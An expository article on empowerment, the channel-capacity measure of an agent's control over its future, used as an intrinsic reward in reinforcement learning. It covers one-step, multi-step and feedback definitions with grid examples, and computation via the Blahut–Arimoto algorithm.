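# Empowerment as an intrinsic reward for learning agents, and why it is hard to optimise jointly with the policy

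## What does empowerment measure, and why use it as a reward?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes next. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different results, and zero when every action leads to the same result. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as a way to rank situations without knowing the agent's task. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, have since used it as a reward. This creates a difficulty that ordinary rewards do not, because the empowerment of a state is the solution to an optimisation problem over ways of acting, and an agent often has to estimate that solution from experience that its own changing behaviour generates.

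### Rewards with and without a task

Reinforcement learning treats an agent and its environment as a loop. At each step the agent is in some state s, for instance a position on a grid, and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities make up the dynamics of the environment, and the agent may or may not know them. The agent's own rule for choosing is its behaviour policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the agent receives a number, the reward r, and learning consists of adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected discounted return, the average value of

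r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A designer normally writes the reward with a task in mind, such as a point for every second that a pole stays upright. This can lead to impressive results, but it typically takes prior knowledge and sometimes subtle design (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*). An intrinsic reward does not refer to a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) also requires that the agent can compute the reward from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. The discounted return has the same form for both kinds of reward, and only the source of r differs.

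### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Empowerment borrows its mathematics from the theory of communication. The basic quantity there is entropy, the average uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after one learns X. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

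I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

which is how much X tells one about Y. It is symmetric, so Y tells one just as much about X.

Now let X be a message that someone sends and Y the message that arrives. The probabilities p(y | x) that y arrives when x is sent describe a channel. For example, a line might carry a single binary digit and flip it a quarter of the time. If the sender uses zeros and ones equally often, the digit that arrives has an entropy of 1 bit, but someone who knows which digit was sent still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which one arrives. The mutual information is the difference, 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a line that never flips the digit.

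Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the line. Someone who only ever sends zeros conveys nothing, however clean the connection. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over messages can reach:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

An example from Jung and colleagues shows why the maximum matters for agents. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can decide which of the two states comes next. But if it chooses uniformly at random, the mutual information between action and outcome is only about 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), less than a tenth of a bit, which would suggest that it has almost no influence. If it instead chooses the last action half the time and one of the other 99 the rest of the time, the mutual information rises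 to 0.69 nats, exactly 1 bit, which is the capacity.

### The definition, at three places on a grid

Empowerment applies capacity to the channel that runs from an agent's action A to the next state S′. In its simplest, one-step form it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The current state s is fixed, while A and S′ are random. The maximum is over p(a), which is called the source distribution. The same idea applies when A is a sequence of actions instead of a single action.

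In the original definition, the output of the channel is the agent's later sensor reading, so influence counts only where the agent can perceive it. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of a surgeon who can see that you are able to fire a certain neuron in your brain. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have that control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. For an agent that observes the whole state, the sensor reading and the state are the same.

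One can split the mutual information inside the definition from the side of the outcomes or from the side of the actions:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

On the outcome side, H(S′ | s) is large when many different next states may follow, so it rewards variety. H(S′ | A, s) is the unpredictability that remains once the action is known, so subtracting it removes variety due to chance alone and rewards actions with dependable results. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the combination as variety plus controllability. The difference H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) always equals H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s). On the action side, H(A | s) rewards spreading choices over many actions, and subtracting H(A | S′, s) penalises actions whose results look alike, because an observer who sees only the resulting state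 could not tell which action the agent took.

For example, an agent on a grid can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays in place.

In an open cell, the five actions lead deterministically to five different cells, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero. The entropy of the next state is greatest when the agent picks all five actions equally often, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

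In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying, so the five actions yield only three outcomes. An agent that still picks uniformly among its actions stays put three times out of five and reaches each neighbouring cell once in five, which gives 1.37 bits. The action side of the equation gives the same number. The choice of action has 2.32 bits of entropy, but whenever the agent has not moved, three actions could explain it, and that ambiguity subtracts 0.95 bits on average. A better source distribution gives each *outcome* a probability of one third, for instance by choosing uniformly among the three actions that don't run into a wall. It reaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is the maximum for three outcomes.

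The last example is a teleporter that sends the agent to one of 100 grid cells at random, whatever action it takes. The entropy of the next state is 6.64 bits, far more than anywhere else on the grid. But knowing the action doesn't reduce it, so H(S′ | A, s) is also 6.64 bits and the difference is 0 for every source distribution. A doctoral thesis by Capdepuy (2011), *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, pairs this kind of channel with its apparent opposite, a static channel in which every action produces the same reading, and an agent has no influence in either.

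In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the general rule that in a discrete world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The open cell and the corner are instances of this rule. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a 10 by 10 maze this way and found one-step values from 1 bit, as in a dead end where the agent can only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits. When chance is involved, as with the teleporter, counting reachable states no longer works and we need the full definition.

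### What an agent could do and what it does

Because of the maximum in its definition, E(s) describes what an agent *could* transmit through its actions from state s. What it does transmit under its present policy is another quantity. Capdepuy drew this line in the thesis, contrasting empowerment, a potential that does not depend on the policy, with the "actual information flow" that a particular controller produces. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, credit Capdepuy with the distinction and call the two quantities potential empowerment and effective empowerment. The word "empowerment" on its own means potential empowerment. For a policy π,

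effective empowerment = I(A; S′ | s) with actions drawn from π, and this is never more than E(s).

In the corner described earlier, potential empowerment is 1.58 bits. A policy that picks uniformly among the five actions has an effective empowerment of 1.37 bits there, while a policy that always stays put has an effective empowerment of zero in the same corner.

To use potential empowerment as a reward, one sets r = E(s) for each state the agent visits and trains the behaviour policy to maximise the discounted return. The agent then heads for states with many controllable futures. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy trained on potential empowerment climbs to the top, where the robot has the widest choice of ways down. A set of policies trained for effective empowerment instead descends by different routes, because the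 robot transmits information by taking distinguishable routes. They note that recent work does not always distinguish the two objectives, and many methods called empowerment maximise the effective kind.

An agent can reach states of high empowerment while its effective empowerment stays at zero, the lowest possible value. For example, suppose an agent starts in the corner of a walled grid and follows a fixed rule that takes it to an edge cell and then into the interior. The empowerment of its position rises from 1.58 bits to 2 bits and then to 2.32. Because the rule determines each action, H(A | s) is zero at every step, and so is the agent's effective empowerment.

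The source distribution and the behaviour policy are both distributions over actions, but they therefore serve different purposes. The first papers left some room for confusion about this. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that the maximising distribution can be interpreted as the one an agent should follow to inject the most information into its sensors. That is correct, but following it does not tell an agent how to reach an empowered state. Salge and colleagues later stressed that the distribution which achieves the capacity differs from the one that governs an empowerment-driven agent, and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives the two separate symbols. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state",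 as opposed to a model of what anyone will do. Belikov points out that an agent cannot literally maximise the empowerment of a state, because the state, the dynamics and the available actions already fix it. Training can change which states the agent visits and how close its own behaviour comes to the capacity there.

### Where the idea came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv set out to solve a partly biological problem. Natural selection gives sparse feedback, since an animal that makes a fatal mistake learns nothing from it, and a population can try only a small fraction of the behaviours open to it. They conjectured that organisms might benefit from a utility function that gives guidance between these rare signals. They wanted the function to be local, so that an individual could evaluate its present state without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of past experience. It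 also had to be universal, with the same definition serving any species in any niche. Homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar, only partly meets these requirements. Its mechanism is general, but evolution has to settle which variables to regulate separately for each kind of organism.

Klyubin and colleagues looked for a candidate in what more specific goods have in common. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all give their owner more options. They summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Players of the board game Othello had similarly come to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player. But counting actions is inadequate as a general measure, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Channel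 capacity accounts for both.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open* why the measure ignores what the agent actually does. They suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body with its sensors and actuators in its surroundings. They also tried the measure on a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The usual aim is to keep the pole upright, but they specified no aim and let the system choose its actions by local empowerment maximisation alone. Salge and colleagues count pole balancing among the problems that empowerment has handled successfully.

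Salge, Glackin and Polani mention two forerunners from other fields in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster resolved always to act so as to increase the number of choices. According to Martin Seligman's work in psychology on learned helplessness, people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none. Empowerment, as a channel capacity, is zero in those situations.

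### Curiosity, and the case for a general-purpose reward

Most other intrinsic rewards concern learning. An agent receives a novelty reward for reaching states it has rarely visited, and a prediction-error reward for observations its model failed to predict. Both depend on the agent's history, so a familiar state yields less reward than it did on the first visit. Empowerment instead depends on the futures available from a state. Salge and colleagues describe learning-based rewards as indicating what would be a good thing to do, and empowerment as indicating what would be a good state to be in. They observe that a reward based on good states still gives an agent a reason to act when it has nothing new to learn.

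At the random teleporter, a plain prediction-error reward can stay positive forever, because no amount of experience makes the destination predictable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, an early and more careful scheme, steers the agent away from pure noise by rewarding novelty that it can learn. Empowerment at the teleporter is zero from the start, but empowerment alone gives an agent in a highly empowered state no reason to find out what lies in the next room. In their 2013 chapter, Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity, and say that its purpose is to identify preferred states once the agent knows the local dynamics.

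The same chapter opens with an example that suggests why such states are worth preferring. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and the chapter takes this as a sign that we value being prepared without working out what for. It then proposes the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment supplies a motivation that does not depend on any task, yet produces behaviour that is useful for a range of goals. The hypothesis is deliberately general, and the chapter concedes that it may be unsuitable for experiment until someone applies it to a specific scenario or task. Later researchers have tested parts of it, and Ji and colleagues offer a partial proof.

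Empowerment is appealing as a reward partly because it steers an agent away from breaking down, falling into a pit or being eaten, without a designer having to list these outcomes. In each case the agent can no longer affect anything it perceives, so its empowerment is zero. The hypothesis is less convincing when having more options does not help an agent reach its goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments in which an agent can have arbitrarily large influence over details that matter to none of its possible goals. Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, so it counts this influence as much as any other. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a low-empowerment state, even if somebody wants the agent to reach it. For example, a delivery robot trained on this reward alone would wait in the middle of the lobby even if all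 its parcels had to go to the far end of a dead-end corridor.

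## How is it defined over one step, many steps, and with feedback?

One-step empowerment is the same 2.32 bits in every grid cell that has no wall beside it. The middle of a large hall therefore scores the same as the middle of a closet three cells wide, although an agent in the hall has far more places to go. Distinguishing the two requires a definition that covers more than one action. Researchers have extended empowerment to sequences of actions, to weighted sums over several horizons, and to agents that respond to what they see on the way. These versions give the same value only in some environments, so a value in bits means little unless you know which definition was used.

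### Treating a sequence as a single action

The usual extension lets the agent choose n actions in advance, carry them out without looking, and observe the state at the end. The n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the whole sequence to that final state:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The number of steps, n, is the horizon. These action sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent cannot change them in response to what it observes along the way. Salge and colleagues note that this simplifies matters considerably, because each sequence can be treated as a single action and the mathematics of the one-step case still applies. The source distribution is now a distribution over sequences.

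In a world without chance, empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of states within reach, now counted after n steps:

Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of states the agent can reach in n steps)

On an open grid with four moves and the option to stay, the agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 25 in three and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32, 4.64 and 5.93 bits. The number of action sequences grows much faster, as 5ⁿ, from 5 to 125 to 3,125. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the candidate sequences by the number of actions, so long horizons take a lot of computation. But most of these sequences add nothing to the empowerment, because different sequences often lead to the same cell, as north then east and east then north do.

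### Counting paths

Redundant sequences affect the best source distribution. With two steps on the open grid, the agent has 25 sequences but can reach only 13 cells. Five sequences return it to the start, either by staying twice or by making a move and undoing it. Only one sequence, north twice, reaches the cell two places to the north. An agent that picks uniformly among the sequences therefore ends at the start 20% of the time and in that northern cell 4% of the time. This uneven spread reduces the information from the maximum of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, to 3.54 bits.

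In an appendix to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) work out an optimal source for any deterministic world with discrete states. It weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same place. Each of the five sequences that lead back to the start gets a weight of 1/5, and the single sequence to the northernmost cell gets a weight of 1. The weights of the sequences that lead to a given cell add up to 1, so every cell is equally likely. The total weight is 13, the number of reachable cells, and its logarithm is the empowerment. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure for finding a channel's capacity, produces these weights after one update from a uniform distribution, and further updates leave them unchanged.

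Other source distributions work equally well if the final states are uniformly distributed. Ji and colleagues prove the same logarithmic rule by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and ignoring the rest. Mohamed and Rezende observe that an agent sampling from their distribution would explore efficiently, whereas uniformly random sequences would repeatedly take it to states that many sequences reach. This form of path counting requires a deterministic world, because in a stochastic one a single sequence can end in several states.

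### How far ahead to look

In an empty room of 10 by 10 cells, the difference in empowerment between a corner and one of the four middle cells depends on the horizon.

| Horizon | From a corner | From the middle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 3 steps | 10 cells, 3.32 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 5 steps | 21 cells, 4.39 bits | 59 cells, 5.88 bits | 1.49 bits |
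| 10 steps | 64 cells, 6.00 bits | 100 cells, 6.64 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 18 steps | 100 cells, 6.64 bits | 100 cells, 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

With a horizon of one step, an agent that moves towards higher empowerment leaves the wall and then has no reason to go further. With five steps, it has a reason to continue to the middle. With 18 steps, it can get from any cell to any other, so all 100 cells have the same value and the reward no longer favours any of them. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) ran into this problem in a deterministic gridworld. It computed empowerment for 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was mostly flat.

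Empowerment can still differ between states at a long horizon if some moves are irreversible. Jung and colleagues work through a small noisy example with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Its empowerment is zero at every horizon, however many action sequences the agent can choose from. At five steps there are 32 sequences, and from the other states many of them end in the absorbing state.

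The remedy that Schneider and colleagues propose is to add up the empowerment at many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

The sum runs over the length of an episode, and λ lies between 0 and 1. λ resembles the discount factor γ for rewards but is a separate parameter. In the 10 by 10 room, each horizon of 18 or more steps adds the same amount to every cell, so only the shorter horizons affect how the cells rank. Schneider and colleagues, who use the measure to prepare policies for later tasks, slightly overstate its benefit when they say it removes the need to find a suitable horizon for each environment. λ still determines how much the distant future counts, although a poor choice of λ is less likely than a poor choice of horizon to give every state the same value. Each horizon has its own best source distribution, so the sum is not the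 capacity of any single channel and can't be meaningfully compared with an n-step value. For example, a state with 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon has a discounted empowerment of almost 10 in a long episode with λ = 0.9.

### Why feedback matters

The definitions so far assume that the agent gets no feedback before the horizon. Suppose instead that the agent sees a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then chooses an action a, also 0 or 1. The final state is a XOR b, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. It does not include b itself.

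An open-loop agent must choose a before b appears. Whichever action it picks, the final state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the empowerment is 0 bits, as at the random teleporter. An agent that sees b first has complete control, because it can copy b to produce a 0 or choose the opposite of b to produce a 1. If it picks between these two rules with equal probability, the rule can be inferred from the final state, so the agent has transmitted 1 bit.

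That bit is in the choice of rule, not in the action. Under either rule, a is as random as b, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict the final state, and I(A; S₂) is zero even for the agent with complete control. A definition that allows for feedback must therefore change the formula, either by treating the rule as the input or by taking the observations into account along with the actions.

A similar gap can arise before the first action, when an agent does not know which state it is in. If b is already fixed, the states with b = 0 and b = 1 each have a one-step empowerment of 1 bit, but an agent that cannot tell them apart and averages their dynamics computes an empowerment of zero. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment calculated without knowing the state is never more than the average of the values for the separate states. A partial clue, such as knowing which side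 of a landmark the agent is on, gives a value in between. Feedback provides such clues during a sequence of actions.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring much more computation. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, later built a scenario where feedback makes a large difference. Their Windy Bridge is a narrow passage, three steps long, from a cramped area to a wide open one. Water lies on both sides, and wind can push the agent in. Many action sequences chosen in advance end in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge. An agent that moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the cramped side. With feedback, the agent can correct for the wind, and empowerment rises all the way across.

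The measure they used, process empowerment, is

max over policies of I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₙ | s)

With feedback, each action may depend on everything the agent has done and seen since the starting state s. In deterministic worlds, empowerment with feedback equals n-step empowerment, which makes the two directly comparable. As wind adds more randomness, both fall on average and the gap between them widens.

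Process empowerment is correctly 1 bit in the XOR world, but it is also 1 bit in a world that shows a random bit and then repeats it whatever the agent does. The agent has no influence in that second world, but the first observation perfectly predicts the final state, and the formula includes that information. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of observed noise. They describe a variant that excludes it, but prefer the version above because an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it. So in noisy worlds, a gap between process and open-loop empowerment is not always due to better control.

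### Directed information over a window

Information theorists have a quantity for channels with feedback. James Massey's directed information measures how much a sequence of inputs tells one about later outputs, without counting the influence of the outputs on the inputs. Capdepuy brought it into the study of empowerment. For actions and states over a window of n steps it is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, s), summed from t = 1 to n

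Each term of the directed information is the information that the actions up to step t give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already provide. Suppose lights come on at random and an agent presses the button that matches each one. The ordinary mutual information between presses and lights is high, even though the lights determine the presses. The directed information from presses to lights is zero, because no press helps to predict a later light. It is also zero in the world that only repeats a bit, because the earlier state already determines the later one.

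Capdepuy's version uses the agent's observations instead of the full state. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) generalises it by giving the actions and the observations separate time windows, which may or may not overlap. For example, the general form can measure how much the first five actions influence what the agent observes between steps 10 and 20. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) starts from the same form.

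Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information that any history-dependent policy can produce from a state, with the whole trajectory of states as the outcome. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories rather than final states. On the open grid, all 125 three-step action sequences trace different paths, so empowerment is 6.97 bits instead of 4.64. Trajectories that differ only in timing also count separately. One example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues amounts to a hub with four rooms that the agent can enter but not leave. Over three steps, the agent can end in five places, so counting final states gives 2.32 bits. It can enter each room at any of the three steps or stay in the hub throughout, so counting all 13 trajectories gives 3.70 bits.

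Counting trajectories makes the measure less prone to flattening as the window grows. In the 10 by 10 room, the gap between the middle and a corner approaches about 3.6 bits instead of closing. But the agent also gets credit for every detour, even if only its final state matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe their formulation as the most generous measure of the influence an agent could have, and it is never lower than n-step empowerment over the same window.

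Under this definition, feedback no longer gives an advantage in the XOR world. The trajectory contains both b and a XOR b, which together reveal a, so an open-loop agent already scores 1 bit, the same as an agent that reacts to b. Feedback makes a difference in this example only if the outcome is the final state alone.

### Skills that stop at a random time

Ji and colleagues make the choice of rule the input. Their agent picks a skill, a label z that selects one closed-loop way of behaving, and follows it until a random stopping time. The outcome S₊ is the state at that moment. The probability of stopping after t steps is (1 − γ)γᵗ, starting from t = 0, so the outcome follows the skill's state occupancy, the discounted distribution of the states that it visits. Their definition is

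E(s) = max over skill policies and p(z) of I(Z; S₊ | s)

γ sets the timescale instead of a fixed horizon. The average wait is γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is 1 step for γ = 0.5 and 19 steps for γ = 0.95. Ji and colleagues computed the values for a grid divided into two rooms by a wall with one opening. With γ = 0.5, the values were highest at the opening when it was in the middle of the wall, but highest in the centres of the two rooms when the opening was in a corner. With γ = 0.95, they were highest at the opening wherever it was, since an agent there can quickly move into either room.

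The random stopping time also changes the scale of empowerment. Suppose an agent has K skills, and each takes it in one step to a different state, where it then remains. One-step empowerment is log₂ K. Under the skill-based definition, the agent sometimes stops before it has moved, which reveals nothing about the skill, so the value is γ log₂ K. With four skills and γ = 0.9, that is 1.8 bits instead of 2. If the final state of the XOR world persists, a skill must run for two steps before the state reveals which skill was chosen, so the value is γ² bits.

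| Definition | Input | Outcome | Open grid, 3 steps | XOR world | World that repeats b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-step, open loop | action sequence | final state | 4.64 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Process empowerment | actions and earlier observations | final state | 4.64 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Directed information | actions that may respond to earlier states | whole trajectory | 6.97 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
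| Skills | skill label z | state at a random time | no fixed horizon | γ² bits | 0 bits |

Under any one of these definitions, two states can be compared if the actions, the outcome and the horizon or γ stay the same. Comparisons between definitions are more limited. In a deterministic world, the skill-based value is at most the average of the n-step values, weighted by the probability of stopping at each step. It can be lower because the same set of skills has to work for every stopping time, and because an observer who sees only S₊ does not know how long the skill ran. In the open-loop case, the starting state and the dynamics fix the channel, and the maximisation is only over a source distribution. The skill-based version also maximises over how the skills behave, which changes the channel itself.

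### States and sensor readings

In each of these definitions, the outcome can be either the state of the world or the agent's sensor readings. Klyubin and colleagues used sensor readings, while recent work in reinforcement learning mostly uses states. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) covers both with one formula, in which the outcome can be any future variable that the actions affect, and shows that sensing limits empowerment when the outcome is an observation. On the open grid, an agent whose sensor reports only its column can distinguish 7 outcomes after three steps, so its empowerment is 2.81 bits. It can reach 25 cells, so its empowerment would be 4.64 bits with the state as the outcome. A better sensor can therefore increase the agent's empowerment even if it can't reach any new cells.

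Empowerment also depends on what the sensor retains. If the final reading in the XOR world also included b, open-loop empowerment would rise from 0 to 1 bit, with no change in what the agent can do.

In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) treat the environment's state, the sensor value and the agent's memory as separate variables, and note that the agent generally has no access to the true dynamics. A designer with a simulator can still compute empowerment over hidden states and use it as the agent's reward. By Belikov's criterion, that reward would not be intrinsic, because the agent could not calculate it from its own observations.

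## How is it calculated when the dynamics are known?

In a deterministic grid, the empowerment of a cell can be found by counting the states reachable from it. When actions have uncertain results, the calculation requires a search over source distributions, using the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) for every action and outcome. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the same method for computing channel capacities in 1972, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is still the standard way to calculate empowerment in small worlds. It does not apply directly to continuous actions or camera images, so researchers have replaced parts of it with sampling, closed-form formulas and learned linear models.

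### Two maximisations in turn

The derivation starts from the action side of the mutual information. Written as a single average over actions and outcomes, it is

I = Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ p(a | s, s′) / p(a) ]

Here p(a | s, s′) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it went from s to s′. With a horizon of several steps, a stands for a whole action sequence. The formula is awkward to maximise directly because p(a | s, s′) also depends on the source p(a). If the agent takes an action less often, that action is less likely to be the one that led from s to s′.

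Blahut–Arimoto treats the two as separate unknowns. It replaces p(a | s, s′) with a decoder q(a | s, s′), a model that infers which action led from s to s′. (Another name for it is the inverse dynamics model.) The decoder may be right or wrong. The algorithm then maximises

F(p, q) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ q(a | s, s′) / p(a) ]

by alternately adjusting the decoder with the source fixed and the source with the decoder fixed.

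For a fixed source, the best decoder is the correct one. The difference I − F is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's. This divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log₂ (P/Q), is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities:

q(a | s, s′) = p(a) p(s′ | s, a) / Σ p(b) p(s′ | s, b), summed over all actions b

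For a fixed decoder, F is the sum of p(a) [u(a) − log₂ p(a)] over all actions, where

u(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ q(a | s, s′)

is high if the results of action a make it easy to identify. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p(a) = 2^u(a) / Σ 2^u(b)

Later methods keep this alternation but train a neural network as the decoder instead of applying Bayes' rule.

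Substituting one step into the other gives a compact rule, which Jung and colleagues implement. Each update multiplies p(a) by 2^D(a), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. D(a) is the divergence between the distribution of outcomes for action a and the distribution averaged over the source, so it measures how distinctive the action's outcomes are. The mutual information is the average of D(a) under the source.

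### A noisy choice between two actions

Suppose action 1 always leads to outcome x, while action 2 leads to x or y with equal chance. With a uniform source, x occurs three quarters of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Knowing the action leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. The mutual information is the difference, 0.311 bits.

Given y, the exact decoder assigns action 2 a probability of 1. Given x, it assigns 2/3 to action 1 and 1/3 to action 2. The reweighting step then gives action 1 a weight of 2/3, or about 0.667. Action 2's two outcomes are equally likely, so its weight is the geometric mean of 1/3 and 1, or about 0.577. Dividing both weights by their sum gives a new source distribution of about (0.536, 0.464).

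| Updates | Action 1 | Action 2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.320 bits |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.322 bits |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.322 bits |
| Optimum | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 bits |

The optimal source favours the dependable action, but only moderately, because the agent needs action 2 to produce y at all.

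A source can be tested for optimality with the Kuhn–Tucker condition. Every action that the source uses must have the same D(a), and no unused action may have a higher one. The shared value is the capacity. *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) starts from this condition. At (0.6, 0.4), D(a) is 0.322 bits for both actions. At the uniform source it is 0.415 bits for action 1 and 0.208 for action 2, so the update shifts probability towards action 1. For any source, the largest D(a) is also an upper limit on the capacity, so the empowerment is known to lie between 0.311 and 0.415 bits before the first update.

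### Why it converges, and how fast

Blahut–Arimoto doesn't get stuck at a local maximum, even though it updates the source and decoder one at a time, because the mutual information is concave in the source. If you mix two sources, the mixture's conditional entropy H(S′ | A, s) is the average of theirs, while its outcome entropy H(S′ | s) is at least the average. The mixture's mutual information is therefore at least the average, so no local maximum lies below the global one. F is also concave in the source and decoder together, so the alternating updates don't stall before reaching the maximum. The initial source must give every action some probability, because the updates multiply these probabilities and an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

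Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, reproduce Arimoto's argument for how fast the algorithm converges. Let p* be an optimal source. Each update reduces the divergence D(p* ‖ p) by at least the remaining shortfall, which is the capacity minus F. With m actions and a uniform start, the divergence begins at no more than log₂ m and cannot drop below zero, so the shortfalls over all updates add up to at most log₂ m. The shortfall never increases, so after t updates it is at most (log₂ m)/t.

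Nakagawa and colleagues give the tighter form of this bound, which subtracts the entropy of the optimal source from log₂ m. In the two-action example, the bound is then 0.029/t bits, which guarantees an error below 0.003 bits after ten updates. Actual convergence is much faster. Near the optimum, each update removes about 37% of the source's remaining distance from (0.6, 0.4), so the error shrinks exponentially.

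Nakagawa and colleagues show that the algorithm converges exponentially for most channels. The exception is when the optimal source leaves out an action whose D(a) exactly equals the capacity. The error in the source may then shrink only in proportion to 1/t. Their examples have three actions and three outcomes, and the first two actions each produce their own outcome 80% of the time. If the third action produces the third outcome 50% of the time, the optimal source uses that action 14% of the time. If it produces that outcome only 30% of the time, the optimal source drops the action. Convergence is exponential in both cases, but slow at the borderline of about 40%. Removing the borderline action would restore exponential convergence without changing the capacity.

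This exception hardly matters for a reward signal. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that for any fixed small tolerance, the shortfall decreases exponentially until it is within that tolerance. Slow convergence therefore affects only extra precision that an agent would seldom need when comparing two states.

### What the calculation costs

The number of updates is rarely the bottleneck. Each update goes through every combination of input and outcome, and an agent with N actions and a horizon of K steps has N^K action sequences as inputs. With S possible outcomes, one update for one starting state takes about N^K × S operations. A map of all S states takes

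N^K × S² operations per update.

In a noisy version of the 10 by 10 room with five actions, that is 31 million operations at a horizon of five steps and 98 billion at ten.

One factor of S comes from repeating the whole calculation for every state. Value iteration, the standard way to compute ordinary value functions, avoids this by reusing the values of neighbouring states, since a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* points out that empowerment has no such recursion, and each state is a separate optimisation problem. On the open grid, for example, each of the five possible next cells has five cells within one step, but these neighbourhoods overlap and cover only 13 cells in all. The overlap can't be worked out from the neighbours' empowerment values. Some later methods run Blahut–Arimoto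 updates inside value iteration, but to train a policy, not to shorten this calculation.

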